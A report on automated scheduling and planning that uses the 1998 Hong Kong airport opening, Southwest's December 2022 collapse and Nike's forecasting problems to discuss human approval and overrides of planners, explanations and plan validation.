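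Small delays can also cause cancellations. If one of the last crews reaches its legal working limit 15 minutes after its planned departure, a 20-minute delay cancels the flight. The aircraft and crew are then in the wrong city the next morning.

Stock errors spread more slowly. If the record lists 180 tins that do not exist, the planner orders 180 too few and the shelf empties. The lost sales can then lower the next forecast.

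### When the plan keeps changing

Replanning after every update can make a schedule harder to carry out. In the three-aircraft example at the start of this report, F2 is due at 09:05 and can either wait for stand A, with a penalty of 1 per minute, or use the remote stand R, with a penalty of 30. Suppose that before F2 lands, successive estimates put A's ready time at 09:34, 09:36, 09:33 and 09:37. The penalty for waiting would then be 29, 31, 28 and 32, so a planner that always chooses the lowest penalty assigns F2 to A, then R, then A, then R. The final penalty is 2 lower than if F2 had stayed assigned to A, but the ground crew has to change its plans three times.

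Production planners call this nervousness. One remedy is to include the cost of changes in the objective:

$$\min_x \; C(x) + \kappa\, N(x, x_{\text{old}}),$$

where $C$ is the ordinary cost, $N$ counts the changes from the current plan $x_{\text{old}}$, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for each change. With $\kappa = 5$, F2 stays on A through all four estimates. If A's ready time slipped to 10:00, waiting would cost 55 and moving only 35, so the planner would still move F2. Too high a penalty would keep it waiting even then.

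Another remedy is to freeze the near-term schedule, for instance by banning stand changes in the last hour before landing except in an emergency. Crews can then prepare, but the planner has to commit to a stand using a less accurate arrival time. Hong Kong's controllers faced this trade-off on the day their new airport opened.

### Hong Kong's opening day

Hong Kong moved its airport from Kai Tak to Chek Lap Kok overnight and opened it on 6 July 1998. By about noon, every parking stand was full. The Commission of Inquiry on the New Airport's *Detailed summary of airport inquiry report* (1999) identifies two main causes of the disruption, the Flight Information Display System (FIDS) and the handling system at the main cargo terminal. FIDS was supposed to give passengers, airlines and ground crews the time and location of every flight.

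FIDS had its own stand planner, the Terminal Management System (TMS). It performed badly in tests, so managers decided to plan stands with SAS, the constraint-based system that Chun and colleagues built, about three weeks before the opening. SAS had no connection to FIDS, so staff had to copy its stand allocations into TMS by hand to make them appear on the displays. The two planners produced different allocations from the same stand rules, so staff had more corrections to enter.

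The full report of the Commission of Inquiry on the New Airport establishes that at about 1 a.m. that night, Cathay Pacific and Dragonair sent in changes to the aircraft they would use. While staff were entering these flight swaps, SAS froze and its screen went blank. At about 2:30, a duty manager, Anders Yuen, phoned City University, which had supplied the program.

SAS had a check that rejected any aircraft due to leave before it arrived. This rule suits a finished schedule, but a series of swaps can break it temporarily. Suppose three aircraft arrive at 08:00, 09:00 and 11:00 and leave at 10:00, 12:00 and 13:00, and the airline wants them to leave at 13:00, 10:00 and 12:00 instead. If an operator first swaps the first and third departures, the third aircraft is due to leave at 10:00, an hour before it arrives. Swapping the second and third departures would correct this, but SAS rejected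 the first swap.

City University's older system at Kai Tak had accepted such temporary errors. Its developer, Andy Chun, told the inquiry that the stricter check in SAS was deliberate, because bad data might otherwise crash other airport systems. Operators could avoid the problem by correcting the departure time before the swap, but the test scenarios had not covered this case and they had no reason to expect it. City University later disabled the check so that SAS would accept any illogical time. It would have been safer to allow errors during editing and check the schedule before release.

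The Commission listed the crash of SAS, the airport's stand planner, among the minor factors and found too little evidence to divide responsibility for it between the Airport Authority and City University. "Minor" seems right, because by about 4 a.m. staff had a manual system running, with flight numbers on stickers and a printed SAS chart on a whiteboard, and had allocated stands for flights until about 10 a.m. When City University brought a workaround at 8:30, staff were already well ahead with the manual plan.

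### Why the stand plan did not reach the ground crews

Staff could not enter the plan into FIDS quickly enough. The contract required a first response within half a second and 90% of updates within two seconds. Rita Lee, the Authority's FIDS project manager, said a flight swap took from 20 seconds to 15 minutes. The TMS supplier's representative estimated three or four seconds for a typical command and 45 at worst, which was still well outside the contract. The Commission preferred the operators' evidence, partly because staff elsewhere reported waiting more than 20 minutes to assign a baggage belt.

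Yuen said that aircraft were arriving about every two minutes, or about 30 an hour. If confirming a stand took five minutes, the control room's two TMS workstations could handle only 24 an hour. Staff needed more than 36 hours to clear the backlog. Confirmation was slow partly because a database had too little memory and partly because of deadlocks like the one that stopped Remote Agent.

Poor training added to the delay. When staff entered the aircraft flown over from Kai Tak, a FIDS prompt gave them the option of linking each one to its next departure by registration number. They did so to save typing, not knowing that the link would block the only method they had learned for swapping flights. A document from April explained the restriction, but nobody had shown it to them. Even the supplier's TMS specialist did not know about the prompt, and he could not reach the control room until 12:30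 p.m., about ten hours after the trouble started, because he lacked the right permit.

Some of the data was also wrong. The Airport Authority had agreed with the Civil Aviation Department to check arrival times from radar before using them. After two weeks of good test results, the Authority's staff decided to skip the check and didn't tell the department. On opening day, some flights had arrival times that were much too early, and their entries overlapped on the TMS chart. Staff disconnected the radar link at 8:30 and got arrival times by phone and later by fax, often only 5 to 20 minutes before landing instead of the planned 45. By about 2 p.m. the wrong times were gone, but FIDS was still slow, so bad arrival data cannot have been the main cause.

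Controllers confirmed a stand only once they had a reliable arrival time. This avoided some late changes but left ground crews with little or no warning. The crews phoned for stand numbers, found the lines busy, and sent people onto the apron to follow landing aircraft and see where they parked. Their radio network was overloaded too, so even crew members who found the aircraft could struggle to report it. Steps, buses and baggage vehicles arrived late, which delayed departures, and the delayed aircraft kept their stands. Arriving aircraft then had to wait for the first free stand, wherever it was. Stands were changed about 35 times that day, compared with a normal 10 to 20, and some buses had to drive 25 minutes across the airport.

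The next day, controllers began confirming stands an hour before landing, and later two hours before, which in effect introduced a frozen period. On opening day, the whiteboards meant to give ground crews the same information had come too late to help. Managers agreed at about 10 a.m. to set them up, but most of the Authority's witnesses said they were not ready until 7 p.m.

### The missing stress test and the 98.7% figure

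The Authority had planned a stress test on 26 June to check whether FIDS could cope with a full load, but postponed it until after the opening. Michael Korkowski, an engineer at the software contractor EDS, testified that his team had 38 faults to fix first. According to the South China Morning Post's *Engineers 'too busy' to check on flight data system*, he agreed that a few stress tests would have exposed more faults.

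The test would have taken three to five days to prepare and one or two to run. The Authority's terminal systems manager thought it was meant to simulate the traffic expected in 2010 and could wait. But the inquiry's experts thought a test with just the opening day's traffic would have helped identify the causes of the slow response. The airport's five trials were a poor substitute. The last one compressed 114 flights into three hours without live data, and none of the five properly tested flight swaps.

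The Commission concluded that a stress test would probably have revealed the performance problems, but it was less sure that anyone could have fixed them in time. The result would therefore have been most useful as a reason to postpone the opening. The director responsible for running the airport did not know that the test had been put off.

Meanwhile, the government committee overseeing the opening received a paper that put the reliability of FIDS "as a whole" at 98.7%. The figure came from a test between 14 and 20 June and covered only the availability of the main servers. Someone editing a draft had added the query "(software ?)" beside the claim, but the final version omitted it. The Commission held the Authority's chief executive, Henry Townsend, responsible for the misstatement but did not find that he meant to mislead anyone. Two leading members of the Authority's board also believed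 the figure covered the whole system, and had been told that 95% would be enough to open.

Even a correct description would have been weak evidence, because availability does not measure how quickly a working server responds. Availability of 98.7% means about two hours of downtime a week. On opening day, FIDS was running most of the time but was too slow to use.

The Commissioners thought the misstatement did limited harm because the committee already distrusted FIDS and was relying more on a standby version. The standby had passed its test on 30 June, but *Chaos could have been much worse, expert claims*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that it had "no chance" of being used six days later because the airlines did not know how to work it.

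### Cargo staff switch to manual

Hong Kong Air Cargo Terminals Limited (HACTL) ran the larger of the two cargo terminals, where automatic cranes stored and retrieved containers. At about 2 a.m. on opening day one crane stopped, and staff began operating it manually. About 30 waiting orders then took three hours instead of one. By 9 a.m., most of the cranes were in manual mode.

HACTL had promised to have 75% of its capacity ready and expected to need about 50%. If every crane slowed down as much as the first, the available equipment could handle only about 25% of full capacity, half the expected load. HACTL had trained its supervisors, but not its lower-grade staff, to work manually, because the terminal was not designed to run entirely that way.

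Manual work also damaged the data. Staff entered some container locations wrongly, late or not at all, so other staff could not find those containers. Searching for them added to the backlog, which led to more manual moves and more errors. During a stock count that night, staff accidentally ran a test program that deleted the container records. They restored an earlier copy, but HACTL no longer trusted its software. On 7 July it stopped accepting most cargo, and the terminal did not return to full operation until 24 August.

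HACTL blamed human error and maintained that its software was sound. The Commission found instead that the main cause was probably a fault between the control program and the storage machinery, which had slowed the cranes and led staff to switch to manual operation. HACTL's spare capacity could have covered a few broken cranes, but not a fault in the program that controlled them all.

City University of Hong Kong's *AI Success Stories* describes a resource optimiser for HACTL's terminal that took more than 50 person-years to develop. The terminal's resource planning system, probably the same program, received too few flight updates on opening day to plan effectively. At 6 p.m., managers disconnected it from the container storage system, and staff had to request each container themselves.

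A faster FIDS, a direct connection from SAS and a rehearsed way of getting stand numbers to ground crews would all have helped the opening more than better optimisation, which would not have prevented the chaos. The inquiry concluded that a delay of about two months would have prevented it, but neither the Airport Authority nor HACTL asked for one.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Better optimisation could have helped Southwest Airlines more. The airline cancelled about 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers over Christmas 2022, according to the US Department of Transportation's 2023 settlement announcement.

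The cancellations began when a severe winter storm hit Denver and Chicago, two of Southwest's main crew bases, shortly before Christmas. Other airlines also cancelled many flights, but most were recovering by 26 December, when Southwest cancelled more than 2,900. The storm therefore explains the first cancellations much better than the later ones.

Southwest then had crews and aircraft in the wrong places. Its crews often moved between cities without returning to a central hub, so a cancellation in Denver could leave a later flight from another city without pilots. Crew members had to phone in to report where they were or get new instructions, and their unions described waits of several hours. Until a scheduler took the call, the airline's records could be out of date, so the planner might be unable to assign an available pilot.

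The crew-recovery software had a separate limit. Southwest told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the program worked as designed, but was built to solve current and future problems, not to clear a backlog of flights that should already have left. The pilots' union told the same committee that the airline had ignored years of warnings about its scheduling technology. Both accounts can be true, because a program can meet its specification and still be inadequate for a foreseeable crisis.

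Schedulers therefore had to match crews with aircraft by hand. Andrew Watterson, the chief operating officer, told employees that the schedulers would come close to a solution, then another disruption would undo their work and they would have to start again. The formula for $P$ describes this problem. Adding schedulers would have reduced the backlog, but they would still have needed to agree on which crew was going where.

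Southwest recovered by cutting its schedule to about a third of its normal size for several days, which gave staff time to move crews and aircraft back into position. It returned to near-normal operations on 30 December. A solver fast enough to handle the backlog might have prevented some of those cancellations, but only if Southwest had reliable crew locations and could send out new assignments quickly.

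The airline later updated the software to handle past cancellations, improved its communication with crews, and bought more de-icing equipment. The government's $140 million penalty was for other problems, mainly poor customer assistance, missing flight notifications and late refunds. It is not an official finding on how much the solver contributed to the collapse.

### Nike's shoe forecasts

In February 2001, Nike warned investors that its quarterly results would be worse than expected, partly because of problems with new demand and supply planning software from i2 Technologies. The problems had taken months to become visible. Nike had too many of some shoes and too few of others, and estimated the lost sales at up to $100 million.

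i2 disputed the blame. It said that Nike had not followed its recommended method for introducing the software, and that its own product was only a small part of Nike's wider $400 million systems project. Both companies had a strong reason to blame the other, as their share prices had fallen sharply.

A 2004 reconstruction in *CIO* magazine supports parts of both accounts. The software was slow and sometimes crashed because it had to handle so many products, but Nike had also customised it heavily and connected it to older systems that stored data in different formats. Staff had to move some data by hand between the forecasting and supply programs. The magazine reported that the system ordered thousands too many Air Garnett basketball shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans.

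Nike had to order shoes from its factories months before they reached the shops, so when the mistakes showed up in sales, it was too late to change many of the orders. Better data connections and a trial on a few products, with staff comparing the proposed orders with their own, would have been more useful than a better optimiser, which would still have planned production for the wrong demand. Nike later moved its shorter-term shoe planning to another system that relied more on retailers' actual orders and less on forecasts.

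## Who approves the schedule and who can override it

At Hong Kong's airport, an operator had to confirm the day's stand plan before other staff received it. Starlink's satellites change course without human approval. Most automated planners fall between these two, and how much control people have depends as much on the time left before the deadline as on who formally approves the plan.

### Four levels of control

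Under advice, a person makes the schedule and may use or ignore the planner's proposal. Under approval, the planner makes the schedule and a person decides whether to release it. In both cases, the schedule goes out only if a person acts. Under supervision by exception, it goes out unless a person intervenes. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe this arrangement at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products while managers monitor the prices and can override them. Under automatic release, the schedule takes effect before anyone can intervene, so people control it only through the rules they set beforehand.

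Sheridan and Verplank drew up a more detailed, ten-step scale of automation in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At one step, the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, so the person has little control if that time is too short for them to use the veto.

Suppose an automated planner finishes 600 stand allocations at 05:40, and ground crews need them at 06:00. A controller who has to approve the plan has two seconds for each allocation. The controller can accept the whole plan or reject it, but rejecting it leaves the airport with no plan at 06:00 unless a fallback is ready. In practice, this approval is close to automatic release.

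Checking a random sample can easily miss errors. If six of the 600 allocations are wrong and the controller has time to check 30 at random, the chance of finding even one error is about 26%. Checking the 30 allocations with the oldest data would probably work better, but the controller would then be relying on the rule that picks them.

### Who determines the content

A person may approve a schedule produced entirely by a learned model, or one that a conventional solver built with only a hint from a model. Liu and colleagues separate these cases by asking whether the learned model's output fixes or removes any choice in a way that no later step can reverse. If it does not, the system is solver-led. If it does, technical authority is shared when a conventional procedure still makes binding choices of its own, and the system is model-led when no such procedure remains.

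In the three-aircraft example, the system is solver-led if a learned model suggests stand A for F3 but the solver can assign F3 to another stand. Authority is shared if the suggestion is final and the solver places only F1 and F2. The system is model-led if the model ranks the aircraft and a fixed rule gives each, in that order, the first suitable free stand, because the ranking then determines which stand each aircraft gets.

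A scheduling system stays in the same category if it adds a checker that can only accept or block a schedule, or a fallback that runs only after a failure. Buyers therefore learn little from a supplier's statement that its product "includes an optimiser" until they know which choices the optimiser can still change.

Whether a learned model or a solver leads the scheduling does not determine who may release the schedule. Liu and colleagues distinguish the rights to specify the problem, approve release, intervene, and change the system. They warn that having a person involved does not show who holds any of these rights. The Carruthers telescope's scheduler appears to be model-led, since a learned policy picks the activity blocks and the mask only forbids some of them. But two teams must validate each schedule before it goes to the spacecraft. A solver-led system could release its schedules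 without human approval.

An organisation can also expand an automated scheduler's role in stages. The disk-drive maker Seagate started with local trials of a solver-led scheduler and could adjust how strongly it guided production before giving it broader control. The scheduler has run continuously since June 2022, with operators monitoring it.

Liu and colleagues propose giving the rights to approve and override a schedule to people who have the relevant information and answer for the result, provided they can coordinate in time and reverse a bad intervention. This is sensible, but the field cases in their review describe different arrangements without measuring which works best.

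### What happens when people change the plan

The best evidence on overrides comes from retailing, where software proposes thousands of similar decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports an experiment at a chain that sells car parts. The chain's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could choose to keep them. The chain followed the software's recommendations in a random selection of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

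Merchants did increase profit on products whose sales were still growing, but they reduced it on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that past sales are a poor guide to future sales of a growing product, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants changed the forecast that went into the inventory algorithm. This raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. The two experiments involved different decisions, so they don't prove that changing an algorithm's input is always better than changing its output.

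The sandwich shop example shows why correcting the forecast might work better than overriding the order. Suppose the buyer knows about the promotion that raises mean demand to 130. If the buyer corrects the forecast, the planner orders 143, at an average cost of 51 a day. If the buyer instead changes the order to 130, the expected number of customers, there is no safety stock and the average cost is 64 a day. The buyer has the same information in both cases, but only the first uses the planner's calculation of how much extra to order.

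Some overrides reveal a cost that the model leaves out. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. Their changes appear to have improved on the software, which ignored in-store handling costs and the extra sales that fuller shelves might bring.

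The researchers then built an ordering method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. So when staff keep making the same correction, it is often better to add it to the model than to rely on them to repeat it. That would not work for a one-off event, such as roadworks outside one shop.

People can also make predictable mistakes. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at three stores of an upmarket European chain. Users ordered less than the system proposed in 8.6% of cases. They were about 22% more likely to cut the order if the product had sold out in the previous week, although a sell-out is usually a reason to order more. They seem to have mistaken sales for demand, the same error that shrinks the sandwich shop's orders.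 A good system estimates the sales lost to a sell-out and proposes a larger order, which looks excessive to someone considering only the sales figures.

According to the study's statistical model, a cut made soon after a stockout had a 37% chance of being followed by another stockout, compared with 15% for other cuts. About 70% of that gap, measured on the model's own scale, arises because products that have just run out tend to run out again even without a cut.

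Banning all cuts would be an overreaction, because only 154 of 842 cuts in a second dataset, from two other stores, led to a stockout. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the software had blocked some of the cuts.

| Cuts blocked | Number blocked | Of these, cuts that led to a stockout | Change in profit | Change in holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
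| Large cuts | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

Profit per unit averaged about four times the holding cost. Blocking small cuts would therefore have lost money, while blocking cuts after a stockout would have earned slightly more than four times what it cost. But these results are calculated from past orders, and users might have found ways around a real block.

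A Chinese vending company tested a different restriction on real workers. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. One group could not override the restocking plan, another could override it freely, and the third could reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine. Free overrides reduced stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides reduced stock by 1.28% without harming sales.

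The limit of two changes kept about two thirds of the stock reduction, apparently because workers saved their changes for the products they knew most about. The benefit was largest for experienced workers and for products in the growth stage, which agrees with the car-parts experiment. The right limit may differ elsewhere, since an airport controller may have 50 good reasons to change the plan during a storm.

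Human judgment did better still in a classroom inventory game. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), Baek, Fu and colleagues had 69 people manage stock with different kinds of help and measured profit on a common scale.

| Who made the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model using the formula | 0.482 |
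| Person, advised by the language model and formula | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

In the inventory game, people improved the result when they made each final decision, for instance by noticing a missing shipment that the language model had failed to detect. Occasional guidance from people did not improve on the language model working alone. But each participant managed only one product at a time and could think about every order, which a buyer with thousands of products cannot do. The game is therefore better evidence for human approval when there is time to consider each order than for human approval in general.

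### Accepting bad schedules and rejecting good ones

A knowledgeable reviewer can make a good planner's orders worse. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 orders, of which 20 are wrong. A buyer corrects 10 of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the 980 good ones, which adds 49 new mistakes. The review is worthwhile only if each error caught would have cost at least about five times as much as an unnecessary change. If the planner improves until only five orders are wrong, the same buyer will correct two or three and spoil about 50. Reviewers therefore need to be more selective about what they change as the planner improves.

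Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject useful software. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* cites research that found it stronger among practitioners than students, and suggests that people feel uncomfortable with a calculation they cannot follow. In another field study of store ordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), managers often delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. Spiliotopoulou found that players of a planning game scored lower the further they departed from an AI tool's advice, though this may be partly because weaker players departed further.

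Managers sometimes reject a model's recommendations because the people affected have different interests. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports on managers who could override a model's advice on which products shops should stock. For company-owned shops, only 7% of overrides were decisions not to stock a recommended product. For independent shops the figure was 37%, in line with the owners' preferences. The magazine treats these as worse decisions because the products would probably have sold, but an owner who has to pay for unsold stock might reasonably disagree.

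The opposite mistake is to accept a bad schedule because it came from a computer. The 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, found this in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. Wrongful acceptance is harder to measure than rejection, because an override log records only the proposals that people changed. A 100% acceptance rate could mean that the software plans very well or that the reviewer has stopped checking its schedules. Managers could test whether reviewers are checking by putting a known error into a practice schedule and counting how many of them catch it.

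### Asking for the alternative

An explanation can help a reviewer tell a good proposal from a bad one. People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind, such as "why this stand and not that one?" A contrastive explanation answers by comparing the two. The planner adds the user's alternative as a constraint, solves the problem again and reports the difference:

$$\Delta = \min_{x \in X \cap Q} C(x) - C(x^*).$$

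Here $x^*$ is the proposed schedule, $C$ is the cost, $X$ is the set of feasible schedules and $Q$ is the set of schedules that contain the user's alternative.

In the three-aircraft example, a controller might ask why F2 waits for stand A when it could go straight to the remote stand R. The solver assigns F2 to R and finds a lowest cost of 30, which is 20 more than that of the proposed schedule. If the controller asks about stand B, there is no feasible schedule, and the explanation is that a rule bans wide-bodied aircraft there. The "Why" command in Hong Kong's SAS identified the constraints behind a penalty, but a controller also needs the cost of the alternative to decide whether to override.

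Each question requires another search, which may take too long shortly before a deadline. If the solver stops before proving either schedule optimal, $\Delta$ can be negative, meaning the user's idea led to a better schedule. The answer also relies on the model, so it would not account for a digger blocking the way to A if the model did not include it.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues tested this approach in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). In their first user study, most questions people asked about plans were contrastive. A second study found that users benefited from exploring a plan through such questions. These results support the form of the explanation, but they do not show that it makes people better at catching errors.

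However, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Their tasks involved judging reviews and answering exam questions, so the result may not carry over to schedules. In Baek and colleagues' game, people who read the language model's reasoning earned more than those who had only the formula's advice, but they also received better recommendations, so the reasoning may not be why they earned more. In a convincing test, researchers would show controllers a mixture of good and faulty schedules, with and without contrastive answers, and count how often they accepted faulty schedules or rejected good ones.

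### Who has to wait

An airline can learn from an explanation that moving its flight forward would worsen the schedule's score by 20 points, but the explanation cannot justify the value of a point. That value depends on the weights someone chose for the objective, and those weights can determine which flights wait.

The earlier runway example had two heavy aircraft and two medium ones, with a medium aircraft needing an extra minute behind a heavy one. Suppose one airline operates both heavy aircraft, each carrying 300 passengers, and another operates both medium ones, each carrying 150.

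| What the planner minimises | Best order | Heavy aircraft's airline waits | Medium aircraft's airline waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay of the aircraft | M1, M2, H1, H2 | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| The longer of the two airlines' delays | M1, H1, H2, M2 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total delay of the passengers | H1, H2, M1, M2 | 1 minute | 7 minutes |

All three orders are safe, and a solver can prove that each is optimal for its own objective. Sharing the delay more evenly adds one minute to the total delay of the first order. Counting passengers instead of aircraft reverses the order, so even a technical-sounding choice favours one airline.

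A delay of a few minutes hardly matters on one morning, but the same objective could delay the same airline every day. The airport could track each airline's total delay and give more weight to whichever has waited longer that month. Airlines would then need to agree on what counts as a delay, since waiting should not count if the flight was not ready.

Shops have a similar problem during shortages. Suppose 60 units remain for a large shop that could sell 100 and a small one that could sell 20. Sending all 60 to the large shop would sell as many as splitting them, and would save a delivery. But the small shop would then record no sales, and a planner that estimates demand from sales alone would send it less next time.

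Equal shares may be the wrong aim for military units. If two units each get half a load of fuel, neither might be able to move, while a full load would let one of them move. A commander has to decide which unit matters more, and a planner can only apply that decision consistently.

Overrides can undermine fair weights too. If airlines learn that they can get a better stand by phoning the control room, those that call most will get the best stands. Recording who benefits from each override would expose this.

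### Losing practice and taking the blame

People who approve schedules gradually stop making schedules themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled and leaves them with the rare cases that need the most skill.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Scheduling is almost entirely mental work, so schedulers may be more at risk of losing their skills than pilots, although a study of pilots cannot establish that.

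Each person has to practise often enough. If 12 controllers take turns at one manual shift a month, each practises only once a year. They could practise more often without disrupting the airport by making a plan by hand while the airport follows the planner's version, then comparing the two. This would keep up their skills and might also reveal rules the planner lacks.

Approval also affects who takes the blame. If one of those 600 stand allocations leads to an accident, the controller who approved it in two seconds is an obvious person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Responsibility may lie instead with whoever entered the wrong stand size, left out a rule, or allowed only 20 minutes for the review.

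Working out who was responsible afterwards requires records of the data, the model version, the original proposal, and every change and the reason for it. Without enough evidence, responsibility can stay unresolved, as it did after Hong Kong airport's stand-planning system crashed.

### When to release automatically

Automatic release makes sense when there are many decisions, each error does little harm and there is little time to act. A collision-avoidance manoeuvre may not leave time for approval. There is time to review a soup order, but the review may cost more than it saves, and the car-parts and vending experiments show that letting reviewers override the system without restriction can reduce profit or sales. Better checks and a timely fallback strengthen the case for automatic release.

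The argument for human approval is strongest where one mistake can be very expensive. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe two pricing errors that a person would have noticed at once. Unsupervised pricing software offered a textbook for $23 million, and in another case software priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost small sellers up to £100,000.

A simple limit on prices would do the same, and it works at any speed. But somebody has to think of the limit beforehand, while a person can sometimes recognise a failure that nobody foresaw. Human supervision can also make results worse. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* cites a finding by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca that users who departed from a fashion retailer's pricing recommendations reduced its revenue.

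An organisation can set different levels of control for different decisions. An officer should approve a decision as large as diverting 30 cargo aircraft, and the law may require a person to approve some decisions anyway. A retailer could release ordinary stock orders automatically and hold any that are more than twice the usual size for approval.

The number of orders held for review has to match the time staff have to check them. If 200 of 10,000 orders exceed the limit and each takes three minutes to check, staff need ten hours. With only five hours, they could check the 100 with the most money at stake and release the rest, or delay orders for items that are still well stocked. If they had to approve all 200 in five hours, they would be signing orders without enough time to check them properly.

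## Checking a plan and the model behind it

A controller who has two seconds to check each of 600 stand allocations cannot check them properly, but a program can test them all against the airport's written rules in less than a second. How useful this test is depends on what staff need to establish. Liu and colleagues distinguish four questions: whether the schedule is feasible, how good it is, whether the evidence behind the planner applies to today's case, and what happens if a check fails or the planner misses its deadline. Staff can start on the first two before they release a schedule, but evidence on the last two comes mainly from trials and monitoring in live use.

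### Replaying a plan

VAL is a standard checker for plans written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for describing actions, their preconditions and their effects. It does no searching of its own. It takes the description of the actions, the starting state, the goal and a finished plan, and replays the plan. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) and *SCOPE* (2026), which both use a checker of this kind, describe the steps:

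1. Check that every object in the next action exists and is of the right type.
2. Check that the action's preconditions hold in the current state.
3. Apply the action's effects to get the next state, and return to step 1.
4. After the last action, check that the final state satisfies the goal.

Suppose a truck and a crate are at the depot, and the goal is to get the crate to the port. The plan is to drive to the port, load the crate and unload it. Driving is possible, so the truck moves to the port. Loading requires the truck and the crate to be in the same place, but the crate is still at the depot, so the replay stops at the second action. In *SCOPE*, the checker reports the number of the failed action, the condition that does not hold, and the unmet goals. A person or another program can work out from this that the crate has to be loaded before the truck leaves.

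Checking a stand plan is similar. The checker confirms that each aircraft is allowed on its stand and that no two stays on the same stand overlap or are too close together. Even comparing every pair among 600 stays takes only 179,700 comparisons. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) makes the general point that validating a plan often takes much less computation than generating one. An airport can therefore check every plan it releases, including hurried repairs.

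Quantities that change continuously need more careful checking. Suppose a satellite's battery holds 18 units of energy. The camera uses 3 units a minute for the first 10 minutes, and the solar panels add 2 a minute from minute 5 to minute 20. A checker that compared only the start and the end would pass the plan, because the battery has 18 units at both points. But the battery would be empty after eight minutes. According to *PDDL2.1* (2011), which extended the notation to actions with durations, checking stays practical if quantities change along straight lines or simple curves and simultaneous changes do not interact. With more complicated changes, checking can become a hard mathematical problem.

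A checker is also a program and can contain errors. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) describes a checker that is mathematically proven to accept a plan if and only if the plan fits a short definition of validity. Its developers turned that definition into efficient code in small steps and proved that each step preserved the meaning. The proof does not cover the description of the airport that an operator gives the program.

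Published accounts of scheduling systems rarely mention this kind of checking. Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence of an independent checker for the finished schedule in the representative systems they examined. They chose those systems as illustrations, so their finding does not show how many operations use such a checker, and some may use one without reporting it. Seagate, for example, reports automatic validation, but its account does not establish that separate software tests each schedule.

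The systems mainly rely on two other methods. Some let the planner choose only from permitted options, and others have a solver complete the schedule. The Carruthers telescope uses a mask to limit the planner's options, and two teams then validate the result. With either method, if the code for one rule is wrong, the planner can break that rule every day without triggering an alert.

### A plan that passes but cannot be used

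In the three-aircraft example, F1's late departure led the planner to send F2 to the remote stand R at a cost of 30. Passengers at R need a bus to the terminal. Suppose every bus is busy until 10:30, but the model doesn't include buses. A checker with the same rules passes the schedule because R accepts wide-bodied aircraft, no other aircraft is on it, and the cost of 30 is correct. F2's passengers then sit on the aircraft for nearly an hour and a half. If the model had included buses, the planner would have held F2 until stand A was ready at 09:40, at a cost of 35.

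The checker and the solver worked correctly, but the model was faulty. Each of the three needs its own kind of check.

| What to check | Question | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Does this schedule obey the written rules? | F2 takes stand A five minutes after F1 leaves |
| The solver | Does the program answer correctly whatever problem it receives? | It reports that no schedule exists when one does |
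| The model | Do the written rules and data match the airport? | No rule mentions buses |

A plan checker can catch the missing bus only if its rules come from a source other than the planner's model, such as the bus company's roster. If the model's writer and the checker's writer each overlook 5% of the airport's rules, and their omissions are unrelated, both will miss only about one rule in 400. But if both work from a manual that leaves out buses, the checker won't catch that omission. The developers of Earth Observing-1's software had the same problem when they generated several checks from one model.

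### How far a schedule could be from the best

A feasible schedule can still be a poor one. To limit how poor it could be, a solver compares the cost $C$ of the best schedule it has found with a lower bound $L$, a cost that no schedule can beat. The optimality gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{C - L}{C}.$$

If a stand plan costs 1,000 and the lower bound is 950, the gap is 5%. The best possible plan costs between 950 and 1,000, so further searching can save at most 50. An operator can use that figure to decide whether to keep waiting or release the plan.

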